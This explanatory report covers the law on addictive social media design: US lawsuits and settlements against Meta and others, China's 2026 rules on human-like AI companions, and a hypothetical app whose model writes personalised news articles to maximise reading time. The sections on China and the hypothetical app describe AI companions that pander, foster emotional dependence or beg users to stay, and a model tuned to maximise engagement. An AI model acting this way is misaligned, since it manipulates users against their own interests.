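People have also sued social media companies under existing law. One obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops American courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. A parent who sues because a child saw harmful videos will usually lose for this reason.

Plaintiffs therefore base their claims on features the company built itself. In one case, parents sued Snap after a fatal car crash, arguing that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. In 2021, an appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned the filter, which Snap had made, and didn't depend on holding Snap responsible for anyone's message.

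Young people suing in Los Angeles make the same argument about autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications. They say the companies designed their products negligently and failed to warn people. In the first trial, the judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for the content of other people's posts. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The trial judge let the verdict stand in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

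The table groups the main cases by the stage each had reached in the latest reports, dated August to October 2026.

| Who sued | Result | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman, against Meta and YouTube | Verdict of negligence, $6 million | Meta's appeal |
| New Mexico, against Meta | $375 million in penalties, a $567 million fund and ordered changes to the apps | Meta said it would appeal |
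| Every state except New Mexico and Florida, against Meta | Settlement of up to about $18 billion with design changes | A judge's approval; Meta admitted no wrongdoing |
| Two teenagers in Los Angeles, S.J. and K.D.B. | Settlements with TikTok, YouTube and Meta | Their claims against Snap |
| A school district chosen for an early trial | Settlements with all the companies | Nothing |
| Thousands of other people, schools and local governments | None yet | The claims themselves |

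Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit* reports that the next two teenagers' cases chosen for trial were also settled or withdrawn. When companies settle, they avoid the risk of another verdict, but courts don't get to test the legal argument. A settlement doesn't establish that a design caused harm, and the Los Angeles verdict concerns only one person.

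That verdict doesn't require either company to change its app. The states' agreement does, for users under 18. According to KMUW's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta agreed to:

- a two-hour default limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default;
- no display of like counts on minors' posts;
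- an optional feed without personalisation;
- an independent auditor who can report to the attorneys general.

Because a teenager can't lift the time limit alone, it may do more than TikTok's, which barely reduced use. The optional feed may do little if American teenagers are as uninterested in it as TikTok's European users were in theirs. The New Republic's *Meta Caves With $17 Billion Settlement in Social Media Addiction Case* reports that Meta pays only 70% of the money unless TikTok and YouTube also agree to pay the states and adopt default time limits. This gives the states a reason to press the other companies, and Meta loses less if its young users move elsewhere.

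### Human-like AI in China

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating, so they apply to AI companions but not to ordinary customer-service bots.

Unlike the American companion laws, the measures directly restrict how the chatbot behaves towards the user. Providers must not pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence that damages their real relationships. They must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, send a reminder to anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break, and let users leave easily. The rule on leaving would cover a companion that begs the user to stay when they say goodbye. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

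A ban on excessive pandering comes closer to prohibiting sycophancy than anything in the American laws on companion chatbots. But regulators will have to distinguish pandering from kindness, which researchers find difficult. The same measures also restrict political content, and a rule that gives officials broad power over what a chatbot may say could suppress criticism of the government as well as protect lonely users.

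### A story written for one reader

Suppose a company launches an app that contains only short articles about the day's news. A model writes each article for one reader, based on what that person has finished reading, and the company trains the model to maximise reading time. The reader can't reply, and nobody else sees the article.

This app is a recommender in the everyday sense, because it uses records of behaviour to decide what to show. But it probably isn't an online platform under the Digital Services Act, because no user supplied the articles and the app doesn't spread them to the public. California and New York define an addictive feed as one that selects media "generated or shared by users". On a plain reading, a company would need a parent's consent to show a 14-year-old a personalised feed of strangers' videos, but not one that its own model wrote.

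The app isn't a companion chatbot either, because it doesn't hold a conversation or sustain a relationship. It could become one if the company added a narrator that remembered the reader and asked about their day.

Treating the company as a publisher fits better, but it weakens the company's legal position in one respect. Section 230 protects a company from liability only for information that someone else provided, so it would be a weak defence if the model invented a crime and accused a real person of it. But the accused person would first have to find out about the article, which only one reader would have seen. Publishers also have no general duty to offer an unpersonalised edition or to stop sending notifications at night.

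The AI Act applies whatever the app is called, but its ban on manipulation applies only where there is significant harm. The company behind the app would have to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it. The act requires a visible notice to readers only when AI text is published to inform the public about matters of public interest, and an article generated for one person may not count as published to the public.

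So the main gap is ordinary overuse. Courts may never find that reading for an extra hour each night is significant harm, and the duties that address such use apply only to services with content from other users. The gap is smaller if the feed belongs to a very large platform, because Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act cover the design of the whole service. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also narrow it, because it would cover any trader. Readers could then switch off endless scrolling, and Legal 500 notes that courts and regulators could demand evidence of how the feature works and affects people. But the company could still train its model on reading time.

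China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already count generating content as a form of recommendation, alongside ranking and filtering. They also require services to offer an option that isn't based on the user's personal characteristics. Lawmakers elsewhere could cover generated content too if they defined a feed by how it chooses what to show rather than who made the items.

### Free speech and overreach

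American companies argue that the First Amendment protects how they arrange posts because arranging them is an editorial choice. The Supreme Court largely accepted this in 2024 for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards, but left open whether the protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The argument that output is speech is stronger for a model that writes articles than for one that sorts them. However, in May 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

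Plaintiffs reply that autoplay and a notification at 3 a.m. express no opinion. The companies answer that nobody would scroll all night through videos they found boring, so the harm still depends on content. The companies are right that design and content work together, but a rule can still treat them separately if it applies the same way whatever the screen shows, as a time limit does. The Commission's November case against TikTok would be harder to bring in the United States, because it is partly about videos on particular subjects.

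Another objection is that these laws burden people who don't need protection. Identifying minors can mean checking everyone's age, which takes away some of adults' privacy, and a curfew may cut a lonely teenager off from friends. Privacy-preserving age checks reduce the first problem, and a sympathetic parent can reduce the second by giving permission. For adults, the objection is weaker against a default they can change than against a ban. The proposed off switch restricts hardly anyone, so its critics expect it to have little effect.
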